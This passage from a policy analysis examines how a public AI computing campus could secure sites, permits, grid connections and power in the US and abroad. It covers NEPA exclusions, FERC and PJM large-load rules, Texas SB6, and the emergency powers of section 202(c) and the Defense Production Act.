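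However, NEPA applies to federal actions, which include leasing federal land. A company building on private land may need no major federal approval, so for many developers the exclusion removes a delay they would have avoided by building there. Compared with a private site, the advantage of federal land is therefore smaller than the headline saving of two years.

A public project might also benefit less than a private one from the order's presumption that federal financial help covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA. That presumption wouldn't cover a campus that the government owned and paid for, so the campus would need an exclusion, a full review or new legislation.

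The order also opens a fast track known as FAST-41, named after a 2015 law. A federal council publishes a timetable for every permit a covered project needs and presses agencies to keep to it. The standards for each permit stay the same, and the timetable doesn't bind a county or a utility. FAST-41 also gives opponents two years to challenge a federal permit, instead of the usual six.

Lawsuits remain the main risk of moving quickly. An exclusion leaves the agency a short record to defend, and DOE would use it for unusually large gas plants on contaminated land. WTOP News reported that the cleanup at Paducah, which includes a large plume of polluted groundwater, is expected to last until 2065. Opponents could argue that these are special circumstances in which an exclusion doesn't apply. The government's position improved in May 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure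 Coalition v. Eagle County* to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their reviews. But that case concerned a long impact statement, and courts may look harder at a decision to do almost no review.

The time the order saves depends on what else is delayed. Suppose a full review takes 24 months, an exclusion takes two, and construction takes 30 months after either. The campus would be ready in month 54 with the full review and month 32 with the exclusion.

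| Power arrives | Start with full review | Start with exclusion | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 30 | Month 54 | Month 32 | 22 months |
| Month 40 | Month 54 | Month 40 | 14 months |
| Month 60 | Month 60 | Month 60 | None |

If power takes five years, the faster review only means that the building is finished before it has electricity. The review could help somewhat more at a site like Paducah, where the gas plants would also be at or near the campus, because NextEra could start on the plants sooner as well. NextEra would still have to wait for turbines, since an environmental exclusion doesn't change its place on the manufacturer's waiting list.

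### What host states gave ITER and CERN

Unlike a national project, a joint project needs its members to agree on which country will host it. The members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, disputed until June 2005 whether to build it at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan. Europe valued hosting enough to give Japan several concessions for withdrawing: a share of staff posts and industrial contracts about twice as large as Japan's share of the funding, a Japanese director-general, and European money for fusion research in Japan.

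The host also pays a large share of the cost. The EU covers about 45% of ITER's construction cost, mostly by supplying components, while the other six members cover about 9% each. France pays a fifth of the European share, or about 9% of the total, which is roughly as much as the United States or China pays.

France also provided the 180-hectare site and connections to public services. French contractors cleared the land and levelled a 42-hectare platform for the buildings, moving more than 2 million cubic meters of earth and rock. The components arrive by sea, and the largest are too big for ordinary roads, so France widened roads and strengthened bridges along a 104 km route from the coast. Local and regional governments promised €467 million toward the whole project.

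Supplying ITER with electricity was comparatively easy because a 400-kilovolt line already served the neighboring French nuclear research center, and an extension of about one kilometer was enough. ITER needs about 110 MW for its plant and facilities, rising to 620 MW for peaks of around 30 seconds during experiments. A 2.7 GW AI campus would need about 25 times ITER's steady supply, day and night. Very few existing research sites could get that much power through a short extension, so a host for a joint AI project would have to promise new power plants and lines as well as land.

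CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had an easier start. The Swiss canton of Geneva gave it a site of about 40 hectares in the 1950s, after voters rejected an attempt to keep the laboratory out. France later provided land to extend the site across the border. The laboratory uses about 1.3 TWh of electricity in a year when its largest accelerator is running, an average of about 150 MW. Most of this comes from the French grid, with a smaller backup supply from Switzerland.

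CERN's host states, France and Switzerland, contribute to its budget on the same basis as the other members, roughly in proportion to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget, France around 13% and Switzerland around 4%. Hosting brings jobs, contracts and visiting scientists, but every member, host or not, has one vote in the governing council.

### What the EU asks of gigafactory hosts

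The EU's AI gigafactories resemble a frontier AI campus more than either laboratory does. The European Commission described each one as having around 100,000 advanced AI chips and costing €3 billion to €5 billion. At 2 kW per chip, each would again need about 0.2 GW.

The EU's offer to hosts is small. Under rules that EU governments agreed in January 2026, the EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating countries must contribute at least as much. For €4 billion of equipment, the EU would pay up to €680 million, the countries at least €680 million, and private investors up to €2.64 billion. Bidders must also show that they have a suitable site and enough electricity, which in practice requires a commitment from the local grid company.

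An older European program shows how a host country can get computing time. LUMI, a supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani, occupies a former paper mill with a strong grid connection. The EU paid for half of the machine and controls half of its time. A group of countries shares the other half according to what each contributed, and Finland contributed the most, so it gets the largest share of that half. Dividing time this way works well for scientists with many separate jobs. But a frontier training run needs most of a machine for months, so the partners in a joint AI project would have to agree on which model to train.

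Private investors are supposed to provide most of the money for a gigafactory, and they will want paying customers. Unless the contracts reserve a large share of computing time for public work, a gigafactory could become another data center that helps private labs, as the DOE sites may.

### What the host gains and what the partners risk

At ITER and CERN, the host provided land and utility connections, and the other members shared most of the cost. The host also gained influence beyond its voting rights, because the project has to operate under the host's laws and use its grid.

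ITER must follow French nuclear safety law. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator would not let ITER start welding the main reactor vessel together until it supplied more evidence on radiation protection and on the load that the building could bear. The seven governments paying for the machine had to wait because a regulator in one of them could hold up its assembly. There is no sign that France used this for political advantage, and any competent regulator might have done the same.

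Power shortages create a similar dependence. During the 2022 European energy crisis, CERN stopped its accelerators two weeks early, on 28 November, and planned to run them about 20% less in 2023. It did so voluntarily, to help the French grid and limit its own costs. An AI project could make a similar cut, but it would lose ground to its rivals. If a training run that takes 100 days at full power had only 80% of that power, and speed fell in proportion, it would take 125 days. During a cold winter, the host's government would face pressure to accept that delay, because its own voters would be short of electricity and most of the project's other members would not.

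Partners can reduce this risk when they negotiate. The ITER agreement lets other members withdraw after ten years but doesn't give the host the same right, so Europe can't simply leave the project once the others have paid for it. A treaty for an AI project could also guarantee the electricity supply, with compensation if the host cuts it. The partners could pay for power plants at the site, although the host government would still regulate them and could requisition their output in an emergency. A second campus in another country would give better protection, but the partners would have to split the chips between the two sites or buy more.

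American states bargain over federal projects similarly. *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE's Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (Patel, 2026) listed Idaho among the five initial contenders for DOE's nuclear campuses. Boise State Public Radio reported that Governor Brad Little then told the energy secretary directly that he was concerned about disposing of spent fuel above the state's main aquifer. By December, Tennessee, Utah and Oklahoma had begun drafting agreements, while Idaho was still negotiating. DOE was seeking Idaho's agreement even though it already owns 890 square miles of the state.

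## Moving a public project ahead in the grid queue

A public project that owns its land still needs a grid connection. The Department of Energy's largest planned campus, at Portsmouth, Ohio, is in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 states, where many other customers want the same power. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW. A government could try to move its project ahead of other customers, but federal law limits how far a grid operator can favor one customer, and states control much of the rest of the connection process.

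### How a large load gets connected

A data center is usually a retail customer of a utility, so it applies to the company that owns the nearby transmission lines and rarely to PJM itself. That company's engineers study the local grid. The utility also reports the new load to PJM, which studies the effect on the wider region. The studies estimate what any upgrades would cost and when they could be ready.

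Grid operators traditionally studied requests to use their transmission system one at a time, in the order they arrived. That works badly when many applicants drop out. Suppose a line has 500 MW to spare and three companies each ask for 400 MW. The first request fits, but the second needs an upgrade, and engineers study the third assuming the other two will go ahead. If the first company then withdraws, the second no longer needs its upgrade, and the engineers have to redo both remaining studies.

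PJM began moving to group studies in July 2023 to clear its backlog, according to FERC (2026). In a group study, the engineers would compare all 1,200 MW with the 500 MW available, design one upgrade and split its cost among the applicants according to how much each contributed to the problem. After each phase, applicants must decide whether to stay in. PJM calls this "first-ready, first-served". The group queue handles power plants and requests for new long-term transmission service, while most data centers still go through their local utility's process.

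In its June order, FERC proposed similar readiness tests for large loads, which it defined as new customers needing at least 50 MW at one site. Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee, make larger commitments at each stage and disclose any similar requests for the same campus, because some developers ask several utilities for power and build wherever they get it first. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already charges applicants, but too little to deter any frontier lab. It requires a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study, and another $200,000 if the project needs a more detailed one.

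Readiness tests could hurt a public project more than its rivals. The government can easily show that it controls a site it owns, but a federal agency generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. Microsoft or Amazon can commit to paying for a substation with cash they already have.

### What a better place in the queue is worth

An earlier study helps only if the project would otherwise have to wait for grid power. PJM's current process seems to take about two years, since PJM describes its proposed 12-month replacement as twice as fast. If a special rule cut the public project's study to three months, it would finish 21 months sooner. Suppose construction of the campus starts at once and takes 32 months. If the grid needs no upgrades, the ordinary two-year study would be done before the campus is built, so the faster study would save no time. If the grid needs 36 months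 of work after the study, power would arrive in month 39 instead of month 60, and the project would save the full 21 months. The government would have to start building before it knew whether it could get power, a risk it might accept more readily than a private investor would.

Moving a public project ahead in the queue would delay only rivals waiting for the same spare capacity. To affect labs across a region, the government could also seek firm service for its own project and leave the labs with non-firm service.

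Under PJM's version of non-firm service for data centers beside power plants, customers would get power only when the transmission system has room and there is no emergency, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. They would pay nothing for generation capacity, because PJM wouldn't plan any for them.

This could backfire, because non-firm customers can often connect sooner. SPP created its conditional service for large loads in June 2026 because power plants and line upgrades were taking too long. Customers can use it for up to seven years while they wait for firm supply. A lab that accepted this service might train models for several years while a public project waited for the upgrades that firm service requires. If the lab had batteries or generators, interruptions might barely affect its work.

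Being the last to have its power cut is worth less to a project in an ordinary year, because US grid planners usually aim to limit generation shortages to one day in ten years. The protection would matter more in PJM, which expects to fall short of that standard. It would also prevent some sudden interruptions to training runs, but a few extra hours of computing each year would not decide a race between AI projects.

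### DOE's proposal and FERC's answer

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. DOE argued that connecting a large customer is part of interstate transmission service, just as connecting a power plant is, and that it directly affects wholesale prices (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). States would keep control of retail sales and siting. The proposal would have covered customers of 20 MW or more and let them file joint requests for a data center and its power plant directly with FERC.

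A national rule would have given a future public project a single federal body to persuade, but it would have been open to legal challenge. The law firm Balch & Bingham (2026) saw a risk that FERC would intrude on the states' authority over retail service, siting and the adequacy of supply.

FERC was already cautious about control over individual customers. PJM's independent market monitor had asked FERC to declare that PJM could refuse large loads it couldn't serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint on 23 March 2026 (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026). According to a summary by NYSRC (2026), New York's reliability council, FERC said the monitor had failed to prove its case and the rejection was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues". A better complaint might succeed, but for now a government that wanted PJM to refuse a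 private lab would have no clear rule to cite.

In June, FERC accepted PJM's plan for a faster interconnection track for up to ten large generation projects a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). PJM (2026) expected to offer these projects a connection agreement in about ten months. T&D World's *PJM Board Outlines Plans to Integrate Large Loads in 2026* reports that when the board announced the idea in January, it described a track for state-sponsored generation. The track is the nearest precedent for letting some applicants go first. PJM justified it by citing a shortage of generation, which the new plants would reduce for everyone.

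On 18 June, FERC answered DOE with six orders, one for each regional operator under its authority. It found that PJM's tariff, the rulebook of prices and terms that PJM files with FERC, appeared unjust and unreasonable because it had no clear process for large loads. FERC thought a study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. It also wanted services for customers willing to cut their use, and equipment that would let PJM disconnect a large load remotely in an emergency.

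These changes would speed up private labs as much as a public project. FERC also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements, which protects labs that already have agreements. Sorg and Paullin (2026) noted in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, wrote that a national rule remained possible, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*.

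### PJM's shortfall and the October rejection

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a later year. Its July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability, according to the National Law Review. A 2.7 GW public campus, the size needed to match Microsoft's Fairwater, would widen that gap by about 40% unless it brought its own supply.

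PJM's board responded on 27 July with a plan, which Power Magazine summarized. PJM would keep a registry of large loads and buy extra generating capacity. Early in a shortage, it would curtail new large loads that had no matching new generation and pay them for the cuts.

FERC dealt with the capacity purchase first, accepting its basic design on 29 September but suspending it until 28 February 2027 while PJM worked on who should pay. The plants would not have to be running until the year that starts in June 2032. PJM proposed to cap the average price at $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, capacity for a 2.7 GW campus would cost about $550 million a year. That is small beside the cost of the chips, and both a public project and a frontier lab could afford it.

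On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting and curtailing large loads but kept the registry, which PJM launched three days later. FERC objected that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he wanted state regulators to set the order of curtailment (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

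The October decision makes it harder to use PJM against private labs. PJM lost even though it had a documented shortage and its rule applied to every large newcomer without its own supply. A rule aimed at particular companies would have a weaker case.

### The November filings

PJM made another proposal on 16 November, which would study large loads and power plants together in a single 12-month process with fewer rounds of study than the present one. PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days and expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA. Results would then arrive around the end of 2028, and any upgrades would still have to be built, so the process can't help a public project that hopes to open in 2028.

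The other operators filed different plans, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares:

| Grid operator | Main proposals for large loads |
|---|---|
| PJM | A joint 12-month study, and interim or non-firm service for customers who can cut their use within five minutes |
| SPP (Great Plains) | Conditional service for up to seven years, and a cheaper service that stops when local prices exceed $25 per megawatt-hour |
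| NYISO (New York) | Firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service |
| MISO (Midwest and parts of the South) | Standard contracts for recovering upgrade costs, with financial security |
| CAISO (most of California) | An interim flexible connection, with local utilities still in charge |
| ISO-NE (New England) | Firm service only for customers who bring new power supply |

Under PJM's proposal, a customer that failed to cut its use when told to would lose non-firm service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service. Losing power could ruin a training run, so a lab on non-firm service would need dependable controls, which it can build with money and engineering.

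SPP also wants to cap how much other customers pay for a newcomer's upgrades at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million for each connection point, whichever is lower. For a 1 GW campus, the cap would be $25 million, and the campus would pay the rest over as many as 40 years. A public project that depends on annual appropriations would find it hard to commit to decades of payments without special authority from Congress.

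None of the proposals that Holland & Knight describes would give priority to a government AI project. The comment periods for several were still open in December 2026, and FERC could change or reject any of them.

### Testing a rule that puts a public project first

Suppose PJM filed a rule for any data center that the energy secretary certified as a national AI project. Under this rule, PJM would study the certified data center before all other large loads, reserve firm service for it and cut its power last in a shortage.

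Section 205 of the Federal Power Act bars a utility from giving any customer an "undue preference or advantage" in the services that FERC regulates. A utility may treat customers differently if a relevant difference between them justifies it. FERC would therefore compare the certified campus with a private one of the same size on the same line. If both need 1 GW around the clock, they put the same strain on the grid regardless of who owns them.

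The early study is the easiest part to defend, because FERC claims exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads. PJM could cite its fast-track process for power plants, although those plants reduce a shortage that a new AI campus would worsen. FERC is also skeptical of exemptions based on who owns a utility. In its September order, it provisionally found that letting cooperatives and municipal utilities opt out of PJM's capacity purchase may be unduly discriminatory.

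PJM could write the rule without mentioning ownership, for example by offering an early study to any large load that brings enough new generation and accepts remote disconnection. A public campus at Portsmouth could qualify if it came with the 10 GW of generation planned there. FERC would probably view such a rule favorably, but private labs that met the same conditions would also get early studies.

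Reserving firm service is harder to defend. PJM is already short of capacity, so a reservation would leave less for other customers unless the project paid for new supply. Taking service from labs with signed agreements would conflict with FERC's instruction to protect them.

The promise to cut the campus's power last would probably fail for the same reason as PJM's curtailment plan, because states regulate retail service and most data centers are retail customers. In a similar earlier ruling, in 2025, FERC rejected a proposal by the power supplier Tri-State because parts of it appeared to intrude on retail rate regulation, as NYISO (2025) noted in its comments on DOE's plan. A state could grant the protection by classing the project as a critical load, though state utility laws usually also ban unreasonable preferences.

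A defense purpose would make the case stronger, because Congress has already made exceptions for some defense sites in electricity law. Since 2015, DOE has been able to designate facilities that are critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. Federal agencies must generally follow state utility law when they buy electricity, but a military department may choose another provider if the local utility can't meet unusual reliability standards that national defense requires. Neither provision moves a site up the queue for new connections.

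FERC would have a weaker legal case if it created the exception on its own. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the commission's duty to serve the public interest was not a general license to promote public welfare and had to be read in light of the purposes of the energy laws, such as plentiful supply at reasonable prices. Winning an AI race is not closely related to those purposes. FERC would need evidence that a particular facility did defense work and that delay would harm that work, and it would be wise to limit the priority to a fixed number of megawatts.

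Even then, the exception might not favor the public project over its rivals, because a private lab doing classified military work could claim the same status for its own data center. To exclude the lab, the government would have to explain why public ownership matters to defense. A statute from Congress would be a much safer way to exclude it than a FERC order.

### Texas makes its own rules

Most of Texas has its own grid, which FERC largely does not regulate. The state's legislature, utility commission and governor therefore hold powers that most other states share with the federal government.

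In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, provide financial security and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Large loads that connect after 2025 must also install equipment that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut them off when it has to impose blackouts. This is the kind of early curtailment that FERC wouldn't let PJM impose. The law exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities from the equipment requirement, and the legislature could amend it to exempt a public AI project too.

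Governor Greg Abbott's audit of data center proposals paused new approvals in August 2026 and delayed ERCOT's collective study. It held up even the 17 large loads that had passed the readiness tests and were waiting only to switch on.

A pause like this can favor the private labs that a public project would be trying to catch. OpenAI's Abilene site was already running, so it could keep training while newcomers waited. Only the governor could have granted an exemption for a new public campus, so a federal project could not count on one.

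### How the Netherlands ranks applicants

Much of the Dutch grid is full, and some businesses face waits into the 2030s. In 2024 the national regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, let grid companies in congested areas move projects of public value ahead of earlier applicants. Projects that relieve congestion, such as suitably operated batteries, come first. Security services, including defense, police and emergency health care, come second, and basic needs such as housing, schools and drinking water come third. All other applicants follow in order of application date.

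European law also requires grid companies not to discriminate between customers. The Dutch regulator tried to meet that requirement by publishing a list of categories, and any applicant that fits one can claim priority. AI is not on the list, so a public research lab probably wouldn't qualify, though a computing center run by the defense ministry might, under security.

The ranking applies to applicants who are waiting and takes no capacity from companies that already have it. In an area with no spare capacity, even a project at the top of the list has to wait until the grid company builds more or another customer gives some up.

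## Emergency powers over electricity and equipment

FERC approval would be hard to get for a grid rule that put a public AI project first, but the executive branch also has emergency powers that don't require it. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets DOE order power plants to run and grid companies to deliver electricity. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president put one buyer's order ahead of another's, or pay to expand production. The Trump administration has used both laws for energy since 2025. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that DOE had gone too far in using section 202(c).

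### The energy emergency of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. Such a declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has attached to national emergencies in other laws, each with its own conditions. It doesn't give the government any power over electricity by itself.

A second order, in April 2025, required DOE to keep online any generation it considered critical in a region at risk of shortages, and to stop plants above 50 MW from leaving the grid, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. DOE did so under section 202(c), although that section has its own test for an emergency.

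### What section 202(c) allows

Congress passed section 202(c) in 1935, with the power shortages of the First World War in mind. It applies in wartime, or when DOE finds an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, by a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or by "other causes". DOE can act on its own initiative, without notice or a hearing. It can require temporary connections between facilities and order whatever generation, delivery, exchange or transmission it thinks will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest.

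The orders usually go to grid operators, utilities and the owners of power plants. They reach Texas too, despite its separate grid.

An order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but DOE can renew it as many times as it considers necessary. Other orders last as long as the emergency does. A company that breaks an environmental law to obey an order is safe from penalties, even if a court later cancels the order. A gas plant at a public campus could therefore temporarily exceed its permitted emissions, although the section probably wouldn't excuse building the plant without a permit.

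The government doesn't normally pay for this. The companies involved negotiate the terms, and FERC sets the compensation if they can't agree. Customers pay most of the cost through their bills.

DOE issued only 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024, about one every two years, mostly for storms, floods and extreme temperatures. National Law Review counts 61 in the last two years. Many of the recent orders keep seven power plants open past their retirement dates.

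### The Campbell ruling

The first of those plants was J.H. Campbell, a 1,560 MW coal plant in Michigan. On 23 May 2025, a week before it was due to close, DOE ordered its owner, Consumers Energy, and the regional grid operator, MISO, to keep it available for 90 days. DOE then kept renewing the order. Michigan regulators and MISO had already approved the closure because Consumers Energy had more than replaced the plant's output, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

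DOE argued that the risk of outages and the electricity needs of data centers amounted to an emergency. On 11 September 2026 the court disagreed in a 3-0 vote (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). Judge Cornelia Pillard called section 202(c) "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (Grist, *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*).

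DOE's own regulations weakened its case. They define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity, and when DOE adopted them in 1981, it said the section didn't let DOE replace sensible planning by utilities. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, adds that courts now decide for themselves whether an emergency is genuine. Until 2024 they often deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

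This reasoning matters for a public AI project because utilities and states can foresee growth in data center demand and have years to plan for it. If a government spent three years planning a 2.7 GW campus and then called its demand "sudden," its argument would be even weaker than DOE's in the Michigan coal plant case.

However, Campbell was still open when the court ruled, almost 16 months after the first order, and it didn't have to close at once. The administration could ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. A government could therefore get more than a year of electricity from an order that a court later found unlawful. It would be harder to do this again. Lawsuits over other plants had been waiting for the Campbell ruling, and opponents can now cite it when they ask a judge to suspend an order early.

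The cost would not deter a large project. Grist reports that keeping Campbell open had cost $259 million, which Consumers Energy wants to recover from customers in Michigan and ten other states. That is roughly $17 million to $20 million a month for a plant that could supply more than half of a 2.7 GW campus. Benesch notes that nobody has settled who bears such costs once a court has cancelled the order that caused them.

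### Backup generators at data centers

DOE can also use Section 202(c) to make data centers a source of power. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorized several grid companies, including ERCOT in Texas and PJM, to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites as a last resort. DOE estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of such generators sitting unused. The orders lasted for days. Their protection from environmental penalties mattered because air permits usually limit how many hours a year diesel generators can run.

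A government could try to use this against a frontier lab by keeping the lab's campus on its own generators while a public campus took the grid power. But the lab could keep training as long as its generators worked, and its main problems would be the cost of fuel and the difficulty of getting it. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 1 GW campus would need about 1.7 million gallons a day, or around 190 tanker trucks. A lab with enough stored fuel could manage this for a few days. Over several months it would probably have to cut its computing, and DOE would have to explain why such a long emergency required diesel.

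### Whether DOE could supply one campus for months

Section 202(c) covers the "delivery" of electricity and doesn't restrict who may receive it, so DOE could argue that an order naming a public AI campus is within the text. DOE has issued fairly specific orders before. During the California power crisis in December 2000, it ordered generators to sell to the state's grid operator. From December 2005 until early 2007, it kept the Potomac River coal plant near Washington available to supply the center of the capital when transmission lines were out of service. This benefited many federal offices, along with everyone else in that part of the city.

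The first obstacle to an order for one campus would be physical, because power plants feed a shared network and nobody can direct one plant's output to one customer. To guarantee 1 GW to a campus, the grid operator needs enough line and transformer capacity to carry it there, and in a shortage it also has to cut power to other customers. DOE can order a temporary connection only if the necessary equipment, such as a substation, already exists.

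DOE has a better chance of controlling who loses power during a real shortage. It could tell PJM to cut a public campus last, for instance because the campus was doing defense work. An emergency order wouldn't depend on PJM's tariff, so it might avoid the objection about state jurisdiction that helped defeat PJM's own curtailment plan. But the protection would end with the shortage, probably within days.

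DOE's power to keep old plants like Campbell open does even less to favor a public project, because the extra electricity is available to every customer in the region. A private lab with a campus nearby could use it just as easily.

Section 215A of the same act is more closely tied to defense. The president must first declare a grid security emergency, which means an actual or imminent attack on the grid or a severe geomagnetic storm, so falling behind in an AI race wouldn't qualify. DOE can then order measures to protect the grid, including the supply to defense sites it has designated as critical. These orders expire even sooner, after 15 days, unless the president states in writing that the emergency continues.

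### Title I of the Defense Production Act

The DPA applies to contracts and supplies across the whole economy, so it could do more for a public project than an electricity order. Section 101(a), in Title I, lets the president give a contract priority, which obliges the supplier to accept the order and fill it first. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding directly how a supply is divided.

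The government uses priority ratings routinely but allocation much more rarely. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* cites government auditors who counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. Most are military, but *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin 2025) also describes civilian uses. The Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the 2017 hurricanes, some of them to restore electrical systems. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used a $489.4 million rated contract to get 30,000 ventilators from General Motors.

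A project can use ratings only if an official determines in writing that it is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The defense secretary makes that determination for military programs, the energy secretary for energy programs, and the homeland security secretary for most others. The legal definition of national defense includes military production, energy production and construction, homeland security, and directly related activities, but it doesn't list AI. A Pentagon project to build military AI would qualify easily, but a civilian research project might have to qualify on the grounds that its power plants are energy production.

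The buyer still pays the ordinary price. A rating has no separate time limit and can last as long as the contract. The law protects suppliers from damages claims by customers whose orders they have to delay. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large company, but its managers could face up to a year in prison.

Electricity itself is a more doubtful case. The energy secretary holds the president's Title I powers over "all forms of energy", so DOE might try to put a rating on a power contract. Suppose a public campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania placed a rated order for 1 GW from it. In theory, the plant's owner would have to supply the campus before Amazon, which has a long-term contract there, and Amazon would lose as much power as the campus gained.

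But when Congress designated energy as a strategic and critical material in 1980, it stated that the designation gave the president no new power to allocate electricity or fuel. DOE would have to rely on the general wording of section 101(a), with little precedent. The closest example is from January 2001, when the federal government used the DPA and a natural gas law to make suppliers keep selling gas to the California utility PG&E. The orders lasted less than three weeks and kept millions of ordinary customers supplied. Taking a reactor's output from one AI developer for years to help another would go far beyond that.

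### The test for energy materials

Section 101(c), a separate Title I power for energy, lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services, or require priority for them, "to maximize domestic energy supplies". The government must first find that the items are scarce, critical and essential for producing, transporting or conserving energy, or for building or maintaining energy facilities. It must also find that this energy work can't reasonably go ahead without using section 101(c).

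These findings don't require a link to defense, so they would suit a civilian AI project that needs a power plant. A gas turbine or a large transformer could meet the first finding fairly easily, but an AI chip could not, because it uses energy rather than producing it.

The stated purpose makes it hard to defend moving a 500 MW turbine from a private lab's power plant to a public project's, though, because the country gets the same 500 MW either way. The government would have to show that the public plant could start sooner, or that the private one would probably never open. Otherwise, the lab could argue that the order had not increased the country's energy supply. A defense rating under section 101(a) avoids that argument because its purpose is to put defense work first.

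Another test applies to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't be met without disrupting the normal market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Deciding where every large transformer in the country goes would trigger this test, but one campus placing rated orders for its own equipment probably wouldn't.

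### Title III and the 2026 determinations

Title III lets the president help companies produce more by offering loans, loan guarantees, purchases, advance commitments to buy, and subsidies, and by installing equipment in private factories. On 20 April 2026, Trump issued five determinations under this title for energy, none of which gives any customer priority over another. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) cites one that declared natural gas transmission, processing and storage, along with liquefied natural gas capacity, essential to national defense.

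Before using section 303, which covers purchases and subsidies, the president must find that the product is essential to defense, that industry won't provide it in time without help, and that the chosen help is the most practical and cost-effective option. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall also requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these requirements whenever a national emergency has been declared. The January 2025 declaration therefore made Title III much easier to use, although it did little to help DOE in the Campbell case.

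Trump used the waiver again in October 2026. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes a determination that lets the defense secretary finance oil production, refining and transport. That month, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Experts doubted the administration's promise that the refining money would lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

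A public project could benefit from the same tool if the government financed power plants and reserved their output, but the usual DPA funding is too small. The gas generation planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, works out at about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, so a 2.7 GW campus would need almost $10 billion of plants. Congress put $1 billion into DPA activities in its 2025 budget law, enough for less than 0.3 GW at that price. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, but much of that is for chemicals, minerals and munitions, and Congress had not approved it by mid-November.

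If the government doesn't reserve the output, Title III helps private labs as well. A subsidized turbine factory sells to the next customer on its list, and a new pipeline can supply a lab's gas plant. Any advantage for the public project would have to come from the contract terms.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time. Agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts, but suppliers still had to honor existing ones, and the protection from damages claims stayed in force. Haynes Boone thought agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under open-ended contracts that already had a rating.

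The gap lasted about six weeks. In November 2025 Congress extended the law to 30 January 2026, as Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records, and later to 30 September 2026. At the start of September, before that extension ran out, Trump signed a temporary funding law that also extended authorities for defense production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026, the day the temporary funding runs out.

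These short extensions are awkward for a project that takes five years to build, but the project can protect itself by signing its equipment contracts early. If it ordered its main equipment under rated contracts in 2027 and the DPA lapsed in 2028, the suppliers would still have to fill those orders first. But it might not be able to get a rating for later orders, such as a replacement part or equipment for a second campus.

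### What the reform bill would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would renew the law until 30 September 2031. Its main change to Title I would limit the president's use of the powers to addressing a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president now needs only to judge that a priority is "necessary or appropriate" for defense, and the bill would delete "or appropriate".

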